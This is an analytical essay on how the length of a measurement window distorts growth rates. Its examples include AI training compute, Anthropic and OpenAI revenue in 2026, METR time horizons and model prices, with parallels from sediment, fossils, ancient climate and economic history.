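Even a five-year window can mislead if it ends at an unusual point. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11-fold a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind announced in October 2017.

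Four years later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The gap between 3.4 months and 5.7 could come from OpenAI's choice of systems, from its window or from a real slowdown after 2017.

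OpenAI chose its systems for their size. Its chart caption, quoted by AI Impacts, describes them as well known and as having "used a lot of compute for their time". But when Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line over nearly the same window with 31 systems instead of OpenAI's 15, the doubling time was still 3.7 months. Leaving out the seven largest systems raised it to 4.5 months. The choice of systems therefore explains part of the gap, and only because the largest ones all came near the end of the window.

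Extending the window to early 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, with or without the largest systems, but a line fitted only to the period after 2017 gives 4.5 months. Growth over the whole period therefore appears slower than growth in either part. This could not happen with rates calculated between endpoints, but it can happen with fitted lines, because two separate lines do not have to meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. The drop reflects which systems are in each window, rather than a cut in the size of training runs. The first window ends with a few enormous Go-playing systems and the second contains many ordinary ones, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either.

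The evidence for a real slowdown is weak. Among systems that set a new record for compute, Sevilla and colleagues found equally fast growth before and after September 2015. The large-scale systems do have a longer doubling time than the others, but there are only 16 of them, and the researchers admit that they initially chose them by intuition.

After making growth look too fast at the end of one window, AlphaGo Zero made it look too slow at the start of the next. In a 2021 analysis described by Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used roughly 500 times as much. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. Over the longer record, the compute used by large-scale systems doubled about every ten months.

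Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* warns that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure overstated the pace of growth in compute by about a factor of two. The error compounds over time, so that over five years a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 200,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for a doubling time of six months.

In *AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI measured how much less compute later systems needed to match an earlier result. For image recognition, the compute needed halved about every 17 months over a long period. Three other results covered shorter periods.

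| Task | Time between systems | Reduction in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3 years | 61-fold | 6.1 months |
| Go | 1 year | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | 3 months | 5-fold | 1.3 months |

The scaling slope between the longest and shortest of these intervals is about −0.6, similar to slopes in Gingerich's collections of fossils. The short and long intervals come from different tasks, as Gingerich's come from different lineages, so the table cannot show that efficiency gains slowed in any one task. The first system to achieve something may also waste a lot of compute that a second attempt can easily save. If so, the fivefold saving in Dota 2 would be a one-time correction, and annualising it to 625-fold would be meaningless.

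### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

The most extreme growth figure of 2026 was for Anthropic's revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said that revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year. That figure comes from compounding one quarter's tripling over four quarters (3⁴ = 81).

Anthropic announced in April that its run-rate revenue was above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. That is roughly 3.33-fold growth in a quarter, which would compound to 123-fold over a year. Rounding the quarterly growth to threefold lowers the annual figure by about a third, to 81-fold.

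Run-rate revenue is already annualised. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. If an unusually busy four weeks at the end of a quarter raised the run rate by 10%, the annualised growth factor for that quarter would be 46% higher, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46.

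Later announcements and reports give run-rate figures through October. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's statements from the spring, the July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the last two figures come from Ehsan. Some figures are lower bounds, such as "above $30 billion", so the growth rates are approximate.

| Period | Run rate | Growth | Annualised growth |
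|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 12 February | $9 billion to $14 billion | 1.56-fold | 40-fold |
| 12 February to 6 April | $14 billion to $30 billion | 2.14-fold | 190-fold |
| 6 April to 31 July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 2.17-fold | 11-fold |
| 31 July to 30 September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.09-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 30 September to 31 October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 1.14-fold | 4.7-fold |
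| All ten months | $9 billion to $81 billion | 9-fold | 14-fold |

At one company, annualised growth ranged from 1.7-fold to 190-fold within a year. From 6 April to the end of October, the annualised rate was about 5.7-fold, a fourteenth of Todd's figure. The difference is smaller in doublings per year, 2.5 against Todd's 6.3, because much of the gap between the annualised figures comes from raising three months' growth to the fourth power.

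In October, Anthropic's annualised revenue did happen to reach 81 times its level in January 2025, about 21 months earlier. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* dates the company's first $1 billion of annualised revenue to that January.

Todd did not expect the rate to last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers. He asked in the post whether Anthropic would return to its longer-run growth of about 10-fold a year or slow to OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. So far, Anthropic's growth has been between those two rates.

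A few months earlier, a short window would have given the opposite error. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and $9 billion by January 2026. It grew 2.25-fold in half a year, or about 5-fold annualised. But Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than 10-fold in each of the past three years. The next table uses these rates to forecast the run rate on 31 October 2026, when it was actually $81 billion.

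| Forecast made | From the latest few months | From the three-year rate of 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $35 billion | $61 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | $370 billion | $110 billion |

The forecast from the recent window was less than half the actual result the first time and more than four times too high the second. The forecast from the three-year rate was 25% too low the first time and 36% too high the second. Both comparisons concern the same company and the same outcome, so they are one case in favour of the longer window and don't establish a general rule.

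Growth rates based on ordinary quarterly revenue, which doesn't use the 28-day formula, also depend heavily on which months are compared. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), followed by $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Annualised growth fell from 36-fold between the first and second quarters to 4.6-fold between the second and third. Third-quarter revenue was up 12-fold from the same quarter of 2025.

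In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests reasons for the weaker third quarter, including the disappointing reception of some Claude models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps lower summer usage. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up, and October's 14% rise is consistent with that. But a one-month recovery is no better evidence than a two-month slowdown, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

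### OpenAI's flat two months

OpenAI's growth, by contrast, stalled after a fast quarter. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to 5-fold growth over a year. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November.

Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, which required another 40% in the fourth quarter. GPT-6, launched in the third quarter, was popular, but GPT-6.2 was poorly received in November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connects the flat revenue with that launch. If revenue comes in bursts after successful releases, a single quarter is a bad sample of the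 long-run rate whether or not it includes a hit, and two flat months are weak evidence that growth has ended.

Growth figures also depend on how a company calculates its annualised revenue. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines its subscription income with a yearly projection based on recent usage. Fortune (2026) warned in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might calculate annualised revenue differently. Their growth rates can still be compared if neither company changes its definition. A change partway through a two-month window could easily outweigh any real growth.

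Figures that combine several companies can also mislead, because total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd points out that Anthropic had long been growing faster than OpenAI and was becoming a larger part of the total.

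Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 222.5, then about 1,429. Its annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The industry's growth really does accelerate, but only while the faster company keeps growing that fast, and Anthropic, the real counterpart of that company, has since slowed down.

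### Claude Mythos: six months of progress in two

The capability claim in Todd's post was that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months, based on Anthropic's AECI. Todd notes that counting to a full release instead of the announcement makes the window three months, which would reduce the speed-up from threefold to twofold.

Other measures gave less support. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's ECI. Todd also estimated that Mythos would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, which again implied six months of progress in two months. But he derived that estimate from the correlation between METR's horizons and the AECI, so it was not independent evidence for the AECI. His estimate at a 50% success rate was about 40 hours, well beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks.

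Todd considers four explanations:

- **Chance or catching up.** Mythos is one data point, and Anthropic had previously been behind on the ECI.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every two months.
- **General skills.** A model that learns to plan and correct its mistakes might handle much longer tasks all at once, and progress on agentic tests would then keep accelerating.
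- **Faster research.** AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled.

Todd finds the first two most plausible. The case against the fourth depends on a further calculation. In February, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity at the median. For Mythos, the geometric mean of their estimates was fourfold. Todd describes this as growth of about 16-fold a year, which extrapolates one doubling in three months to a full year (2⁴ = 16). The calculation also compares a median with a geometric mean. Starting from February's ordinary mean of 2.5-fold gives only 6.6-fold a year.

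Todd doubts the estimates because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If AI raises labour productivity 1.6-fold, as an outside estimate suggests, overall progress would speed up only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power. That is far too little to explain a threefold speed-up.

The explanations predict different speed-ups over longer windows. If Mythos was a one-off jump that put Anthropic four months ahead of the old trend, and growth then returned to normal, the measured speed-up would shrink from threefold over two months to 1.7-fold over six and 1.3-fold over twelve. If the rate of progress had permanently tripled, the speed-up would remain threefold.

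METR's October assessment, described earlier, put the speed-up at about twofold over roughly a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. That interval runs from the prediction for a one-off jump to the prediction for a lasting tripling, so it rules out neither, though the central estimate falls between them. Twelve months at double speed contain 24 months of progress at the old pace. Removing the two months and six months of progress attributed to Mythos leaves 18 months of progress in ten months, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is close to the 1.6- to 1.7-fold that dprkay found after allowing for a jump at Mythos. The two-month figure therefore probably reflected a real speed-up but exaggerated its size. Like the two-month figure, the later estimates depend heavily on the AECI, so a bias in that index would affect both.

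### Do the steepest price falls come from the shortest records?

Epoch AI tracked the lowest available price for running a model that reached a given level of performance on six benchmarks. Depending on the level, that price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not persist.

Its published table has 21 such records. Each begins with the first model to reach a level and ends with the last model to lower that level's price. The rates below come from the fitted prices at the start and end of each record.

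| Length of record | Number of records | Range of yearly price falls | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 months | 5 | 180- to 870-fold | 655-fold |
| 10 to 17 months | 7 | 18- to 240-fold | 47-fold |
| 18 months or more | 9 | 9- to 77-fold | 16-fold |

The steepest price declines come from the shortest records. However, all the short records begin in May or June 2024 and cover performance levels that were new at the time. The pattern could therefore be due to the length of the records, a recent acceleration in price declines, or a tendency for the price of any new performance level to fall fastest at first.

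On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4o fell from $7.50 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to $0.12 between May and December 2024. Over almost the same months, the price of matching the original GPT-4 fell only from $0.13 to $0.12. A general acceleration in 2024 should have lowered both prices substantially. The price of matching GPT-4 had already fallen by a factor of 288 in the first 14 months, so most of the possible savings were gone.

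The choice of endpoint matters as much. The last step in the GPT-4o record came from one cheap model, Phi 4, on 13 December. With Phi 4 as the endpoint, the price fell about 1,200-fold a year from the first point to the last. If the window ends at the previous record low, in September, the rate is 29-fold a year. Phi 4 is also the last point in the other two records that fell by more than 600-fold a year, so the three fastest results are not independent.

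Measurements over short windows also missed large price falls. In the seven and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the price of matching its performance on the same science questions fell from $15 to $6, or 4.4-fold annualised. Over the following six months, it fell another 50-fold.

Estimates from other data differ for reasons besides the time window. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 3-fold a year, with price half-lives of 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Du's rates are much lower than Epoch AI's partly because Du follows price tiers, whose models improve each year, while Epoch AI holds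 performance fixed. The longer window alone therefore does not explain the difference between 3-fold and 900-fold.

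## How can rates from different eras be compared?

Rates from different eras are comparable only over intervals of similar length. The older era usually determines that length, because researchers tend to know the distant past only as averages over long intervals, while they can follow recent decades year by year. A long average hides the fastest stretches within it, so the present can look uniquely fast even when it is not.

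At the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, the ocean surface warmed by about 10 °C in roughly 60,000 years. That is 0.00017 °C a year, or 1/42 of the rate over the past 50 years. Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, give both figures but warn against comparing them directly. One interval is 1,200 times as long as the other, and nobody knows how much the Permian ocean warmed in its fastest 50 years.

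### Why long intervals give lower rates

The geologist Sadler described the same problem in sediment two years before Gingerich's 1983 paper. He compiled nearly 25,000 rates of sediment accumulation, which spanned at least 11 orders of magnitude, and found that the average rate fell as the time span grew. Measurement error and the compaction of buried layers contributed, but the main cause was that sediment arrives irregularly. A flood may leave a centimetre of mud in a day, and then nothing may settle for years, or a later flood may wash the mud away. Dividing the thickness of a cliff by its age gives a rate that includes all the idle and erosive periods.

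Sadler used the drop in measured rates over longer spans to estimate how much of the sediment record is missing. If sediment builds up at an average of 1 mm a year when measured over 1,000 years but 0.1 mm a year when measured over a million, only about a tenth of the thousand-year spans in that million years have left any sediment.

Randomness alone can produce such gaps. *The Stratigraphic Filter and Bias in Measurement of Geologic Rates* (Schumer, Jerolmack and McElroy, 2011) models ground that rises and falls at random, where a layer survives only if the surface never drops below it again. The chance that a gap lasts longer than n steps shrinks slowly, as 1/√n, so very long gaps are common and a longer interval is likely to contain a longer gap.

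The rate stops falling once steady change outweighs the fluctuations. Where the land or seabed slowly sinks and makes room for new sediment, the accumulation rate eventually becomes constant. This takes about 100 years in the quiet deep sea and 10,000 years or more on river plains. Some erosion rates instead rise with the interval, because a longer interval is more likely to include a rare, extreme burst.

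### Averaging the recent record

The simplest remedy is to average the recent record over a longer interval. Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, so one extinction among 1,000 species in 1,000 years is a rate of 1. Skeptical Science's *The Earth's Sixth Mass Extinction May Be Underway* gives two extinction rates from the same thousand years of data.

| How the data are divided | Extinctions per million species-years | Multiple of the background rate |
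|---|---|---|
| Average over the past 1,000 years | 24 | 13 |
| Highest single year | 693 | 385 |

The smaller multiple is the fairer one to set against fossils, whose dates cannot separate one year from the next. (The larger one is also the highest of a thousand yearly rates, so it has the bias that comes from picking the fastest window.)

Averaging is impossible when the recent record is much shorter than the old intervals. Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, whose paper *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* is the source of the figures above, dealt with this by spreading the recent losses over a longer period. They supposed that all currently threatened species die out, but take as long as a thousand years to do so. The resulting rate would still be far higher than differences in interval length could reasonably explain.

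This test is demanding because spreading the losses out makes the present look slower. However, its result depends on the threatened species actually dying out. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* describes it as uncertain whether extinction today is faster than at any time since the age of the dinosaurs ended.

### Matching intervals

Researchers can directly compare rates from different eras if they were measured over equally long intervals. This removes the effect of interval length but not of other differences between the records, as a dispute over mountain erosion shows. Herman and colleagues compared erosion rates from the last 2 million years with those from 6 to 4 million years ago. In areas that had been under glaciers, the recent rates were often more than four times as high.

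Willenbring and Jerolmack (2016), in *The null hypothesis*, argue that the dating method could make erosion seem to have sped up even if its rate never changed. The method measures how long ago a rock cooled as erosion brought it up from a certain depth. If that depth is 2 kilometres, a rock that cooled 2 million years ago must have risen at least 1 kilometre per million years to have reached the surface. A rock that cooled 6 million years ago could have risen a third as fast. Rocks that cooled recently and rise slowly are still underground, so the recent interval contains only fast rates, while the older one contains both fast and slow rates.

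Before comparing two equal windows, it is therefore worth checking whether slow change would have shown up in both.

### Rescaling by regression

When rates were measured over different intervals, researchers can plot the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval, fit a line, and read off both rates at the same interval. Charles Perreault did this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* with 573 cultural rates, which describe changes in the dimensions of artefacts, such as the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of houses, and 503 biological rates, which describe changes in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

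On raw averages, culture changed 1.5 times as fast as biology. The fitted lines have slopes of about −0.60 for culture and −0.79 for biology, so the gap depends on the measurement interval.

| Interval | Cultural rate (darwins) | Biological rate (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six weeks | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 5.7 |

Over 1,000 years, a typical artefact dimension changes by 42% and a typical animal dimension by 6%. Culture changes faster over intervals of a year or longer, but how much faster depends on the interval. The raw ratio happens to match the one-year ratio and understates the thousand-year ratio almost fourfold. The difference remains when the fossils, which cover only long intervals, are left out. Perreault's coefficients for that case give a ratio of nearly 8 over 1,000 years.

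Human technology appears to have sped up, and in the same data, rates of cultural change from ten times as long ago are on average 44% lower. But older artefacts also tend to have longer intervals between them, and Perreault thinks the link between rate and interval explains at least part of the apparent acceleration.

The comparison has several weak points. Archaeologists find it hard to tell a rapid change in a tradition from the arrival of new people, so the fastest cultural changes may be missing from the data. Some of the fast biological rates may reflect individual animals responding to their surroundings rather than evolution. Perreault leaves open whether the result applies to institutions, language or the performance of information technology. AI measures track performance, and a pot's size is a poor measure of how well it works.

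Kemp and colleagues took 194 past temperature changes from 93 publications and regressed the rate of each change on the length of the interval over which it was measured. The scaling slope was −0.90, so an interval ten times as long gives a rate about one eighth as high. They then rescaled the rates to intervals of 1,000 to 2,000 years, roughly the finest resolution that most records of ancient climate allow. After rescaling, the Permian warming was the fastest in the geological data. They concluded that warming in that event, and in another about 56 million years ago, probably exceeded today's rate over some decades.

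That conclusion depends heavily on the slope. Rescaling the Permian rate from 60,000 years to 50 gives these results:

| Assumed slope | Rate is multiplied by | Permian rate over 50 years | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00017 °C a year | 1/42 |
| −0.5 | 35 | 0.006 °C a year | 0.8 times |
| −0.9 | 590 | 0.10 °C a year | 14 times |

The last row implies 5 °C of warming in 50 years, based on a slope that comes mostly from other events. Scientists also reported many of those events because they thought the changes were significant. Kemp and colleagues partly address this selection bias with 27 detailed records of sea temperature, each from a single site. More than 1.6 million temperature changes from those records show broadly the same pattern.

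The ancient figures are also local, while the modern one is a global average, and local temperatures vary more. The correction therefore makes it plausible that ancient warming was at times as fast as today's, but does not establish this.

Gingerich used temporal scaling to compare modern carbon emissions with those of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago. That event released an estimated 3,000 to 7,000 gigatons of carbon over 3,000 to 20,000 years, according to AGU's *Earth may be 140 years away from reaching carbon levels not seen* (2019). When Gingerich put both on the same time scale, the modern rate was still nine to ten times as high.

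The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Local temperatures rise and fall, so large, fast swings can cancel out in a long average. Carbon emissions mostly add up rather than cancel out, though a long average can still hide bursts of release.

Regression is least reliable for extrapolating beyond the data. Hunt's simulations, described earlier, also tested Gingerich's use of the plot to estimate change over one generation. The estimates were poor and often reflected sampling error more than evolution.

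For example, a trait might follow a random walk with steps of 0.01 standard deviations per generation, while sampling error adds a typical difference of 0.2 between any two samples.

| Interval | True typical difference | Measured typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 generations | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 400 generations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 generation, extrapolated from the measurements | 0.01 | 0.10 |

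The extrapolated rate is ten times too high because the error hardly shrinks as the interval gets shorter. More samples of the same kind would not help. Hunt found that under some realistic conditions, it is impossible to estimate the rate per generation from widely spaced samples.

### Fitting a model of the process

Another approach is to estimate a number that should be the same over any interval. For a random walk, one such number is the squared change divided by time.

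Hunt calculated a rate of this kind for a large set of fossil series and a few family trees. This rate avoids the usual mathematical objections to Gingerich's plots, but it still fell as the interval grew. Hunt concluded that the pattern is not just a statistical artifact, and that something, such as natural selection for a stable form, limits change over long periods.

The new rate therefore did not make short and long intervals comparable, and Hunt doubts that any single rate works equally well for random walks, stasis and directional change.

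The length of the interval affects the measured rate least when the steady trend is larger than the fluctuations around it. Long-run growth in AI capabilities is closer to this case than change in most fossil traits is.

### Comparing totals

Researchers can sometimes avoid using rates from incomplete records by measuring a total instead. The thickness of seabed sediment had suggested that erosion and weathering increased two- to fourfold over recent geological time. Willenbring and Jerolmack object that thickness at one spot leaves out the sediment that settled elsewhere. A river delta, for example, can stop growing upwards while still growing outwards.

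One calculation multiplies the upward growth of coastal deposits by their sideways growth. The product is the total flow of sediment per unit of width, and it was about the same over every interval from years to tens of millions of years.

Chemical evidence also favours a steady rate. The ratio of two forms of beryllium in the ocean, which depends on how fast rock weathers, has hardly changed in 10 million years. The scatter in the data allows an increase of about 20%, but not a doubling. Willenbring and Jerolmack published this as one side of a debate. A global average can also stay steady while individual regions change a lot.

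Two eras can also be compared by how long each took to produce the same total change. According to AGU, Gingerich projects that if emissions keep rising, humans will have released 3,000 gigatons of carbon by 2159, matching the low estimate for the ancient event. That would take about 400 years from the mid-1700s, while the ancient event took at least 3,000 years. Human emissions would reach the high estimate in 2278. This comparison needs no scaling slope, but it relies on a forecast more than a century long.

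For some questions, the total change matters more than the rate. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* links past mass extinctions to warming or cooling of more than 5.2 °C, and notes that the world could warm by that much by about 2100 under heavy fossil fuel use. But the threshold comes from data with a resolution of about a million years. If fast warming harms living things more than slow warming does, the same total change could have very different effects.

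### Economic growth since the Neolithic

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that economic growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. The economy's growth rate, in this view, is proportional to its size:

growth rate = a · Y

where Y is total output and a is a constant. Each time the economy doubles, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 2,000 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and the trend Kremer described would have reached infinity in the early twenty-first century.

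Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind this claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for it. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

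A commenter below the post accepts much of this criticism. They point out that growth appears to have been faster from AD 1 to 1500 than in the previous 10,000 years, but that this result could disappear if the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5.

Suppose the population doubled every 2,000 years throughout, and historians put the figure for AD 1 too low by that factor. They would calculate a doubling time of about 2,270 years before AD 1 and 1,120 years after it. The growth rate would seem to have roughly doubled, although it had not changed. The error has a much larger effect on the later period because that period is shorter.

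The commenter still considers continuous acceleration more likely than a few sudden changes. A model with three separate eras of exponential growth has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best. However, growth has slowed in recent decades, which is hard to reconcile with a hyperbolic trend.

Rescaling the existing figures will not settle whether growth accelerated before 1500, though better data might. The slope needed for rescaling would have to come from the same unreliable population estimates, and correcting for interval length requires assuming how growth varied over time, which is the question we are trying to answer.

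The contrast with modern growth is much more certain. An economy that doubles every 25 years, roughly the modern pace, grows about a thousandfold in 250 years. If output doubled at most three times between AD 1 and 1500, there could still have been short bursts of growth at that pace, but they could have lasted no more than 75 years in total unless later collapses wiped out the gains.

### AI before and after GPT-4

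Data on the early years of large language models are also sparse. METR's time horizon series begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019 and which had a horizon of about 2.4 seconds. Only three models in the series came out before GPT-4.

From GPT-2 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon grew by 1.6 doublings per year over 1,489 days. An equally long window starting with GPT-4 would not end until April 2027, so a fair comparison has to use a shorter window. Claude Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, is a reasonable endpoint because its 12-hour horizon is still below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The window from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 is 1,059 days long.

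The matching window before GPT-4 begins on 19 April 2020. GPT-2 still held the record on that date, but GPT-3 came out 39 days later with a horizon of 0.15 minutes. We can either use GPT-2's horizon as the starting value or estimate one by assuming steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on a logarithmic scale.

| Window of 1,059 days | Horizon at the start | Horizon at the end | Doublings per year |
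|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4, starting from GPT-2's record | 0.04 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2.2 |
| Before GPT-4, assuming steady progress to GPT-3 | 0.13 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 |
| After GPT-4, all tasks | 3.5 minutes | 12 hours | 2.7 |
| After GPT-4, only private tasks for Opus 4.6 | 3.5 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.4 |

Growth was faster after GPT-4 in every combination, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. Most of that range comes from the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Steady progress across that gap is the more natural assumption, since OpenAI must have been developing GPT-3 before its release. This assumption puts the factor toward the higher end of the range.

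METR never retested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on its current tasks. If the earlier window ends with GPT-4's score on the original tasks, about 5.4 minutes, that window's rate rises from 1.6 to 1.8 doublings per year, assuming steady progress. The later window depends on Opus 4.6, and the wide interval around that model's score is enough to give the window's growth rate a standard error of about 0.3 doublings per year. The data therefore favour a moderate speed-up but do not rule out a very small one.

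Adjusting the rates with a scaling slope from another field would not improve the comparison. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, in spring 2025, the horizon grew at 7.2 doublings per year over 51 days. Rescaled to 1,059 days, that rate becomes 1.6 doublings per year with the −½ slope of a random walk, or 0.5 with the −0.9 slope from ancient temperatures. Both are below the measured rate of 2.7 over the later window, because AI progress moves strongly in one direction and does not cancel out as temperature changes do.

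Other measures are little help for the early period. The ECI starts too late. Records of training compute go back to 1952, but they measure an input to AI systems rather than what the systems can do.

The early data cannot show whether progress was ever as fast as in spring 2025, because a two-month burst could easily fall between two releases. They do limit how long such a burst could have lasted. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about 4.5 times in 1,020 days. A frontier series never falls, so those doublings are all the growth that occurred in that period. If the scores are right, progress could have matched the spring 2025 rate for less than eight months of it.

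## Which window should a forecaster use?

A forecaster should use the longest window over which the growth rate has probably stayed the same. A longer window averages out more noise, but if the rate has changed within it, the forecast will partly reflect the old rate. For roughly the first year after the rate changes, the change can be hard to distinguish from a lucky run of scores.

### How much depends on the choice

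The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and extends it at METR's three rates. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work.

| Window starts | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours | September 2027 |
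| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | February 2027 |

After two years, the fastest forecast is 22 times the slowest.

An error in the starting value, by contrast, shifts every forecast date by the same amount, however distant the date is. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people who attempted the tasks would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which shifts forecast dates on the 196-day trend by about eight months. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the horizon starts at the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1, doubles every 218 days and reaches a month of work in 4.8 years. Halving the starting value adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years. The choice of window therefore matters most for forecasts several years ahead.

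### A method tested on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond measured how forecast errors depend on the length of the record, using data on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer, not on AI capabilities. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

In their random walk with drift, the logarithm of a cost changes by μ a year on average, and the random steps have a standard deviation of K. The forecast starts from the latest cost, y(t), and extends the average yearly change over the last m years:

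forecast for τ years ahead = y(t) + τ · [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m

There are two sources of error. New random steps add τK² to the variance. The estimated drift is also wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². If the steps are independent,

variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The next table gives the standard deviation of the error in multiples of K.

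| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 16 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Using 33 years of data instead of 5 lowers the error by only 7% for a forecast one year ahead, but by 43% for one 20 years ahead. A forecaster looking only a year ahead therefore loses little by using a short window, as long as the measurements are accurate.

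To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates and compared them with the known costs. With five-year windows, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Accounting for the tendency of years of fast progress to follow one another closed most of this gap. The errors also shrank as the window grew from 4 years to 16, so Farmer and Lafond recommended the longest window they had tested. Some technologies had trend breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make short windows better.

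Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar modules, with costs falling about 10% a year and K at 0.15. The median forecast is that the price falls from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. Under the simple formula, the standard error of the log price is 0.76, which implies a chance of about 1% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Allowing for correlation between years raises the standard error to 1.03 and the chance to about 5%, the figure they report. With only five years of data, even the simple formula would put the chance at about 10%.

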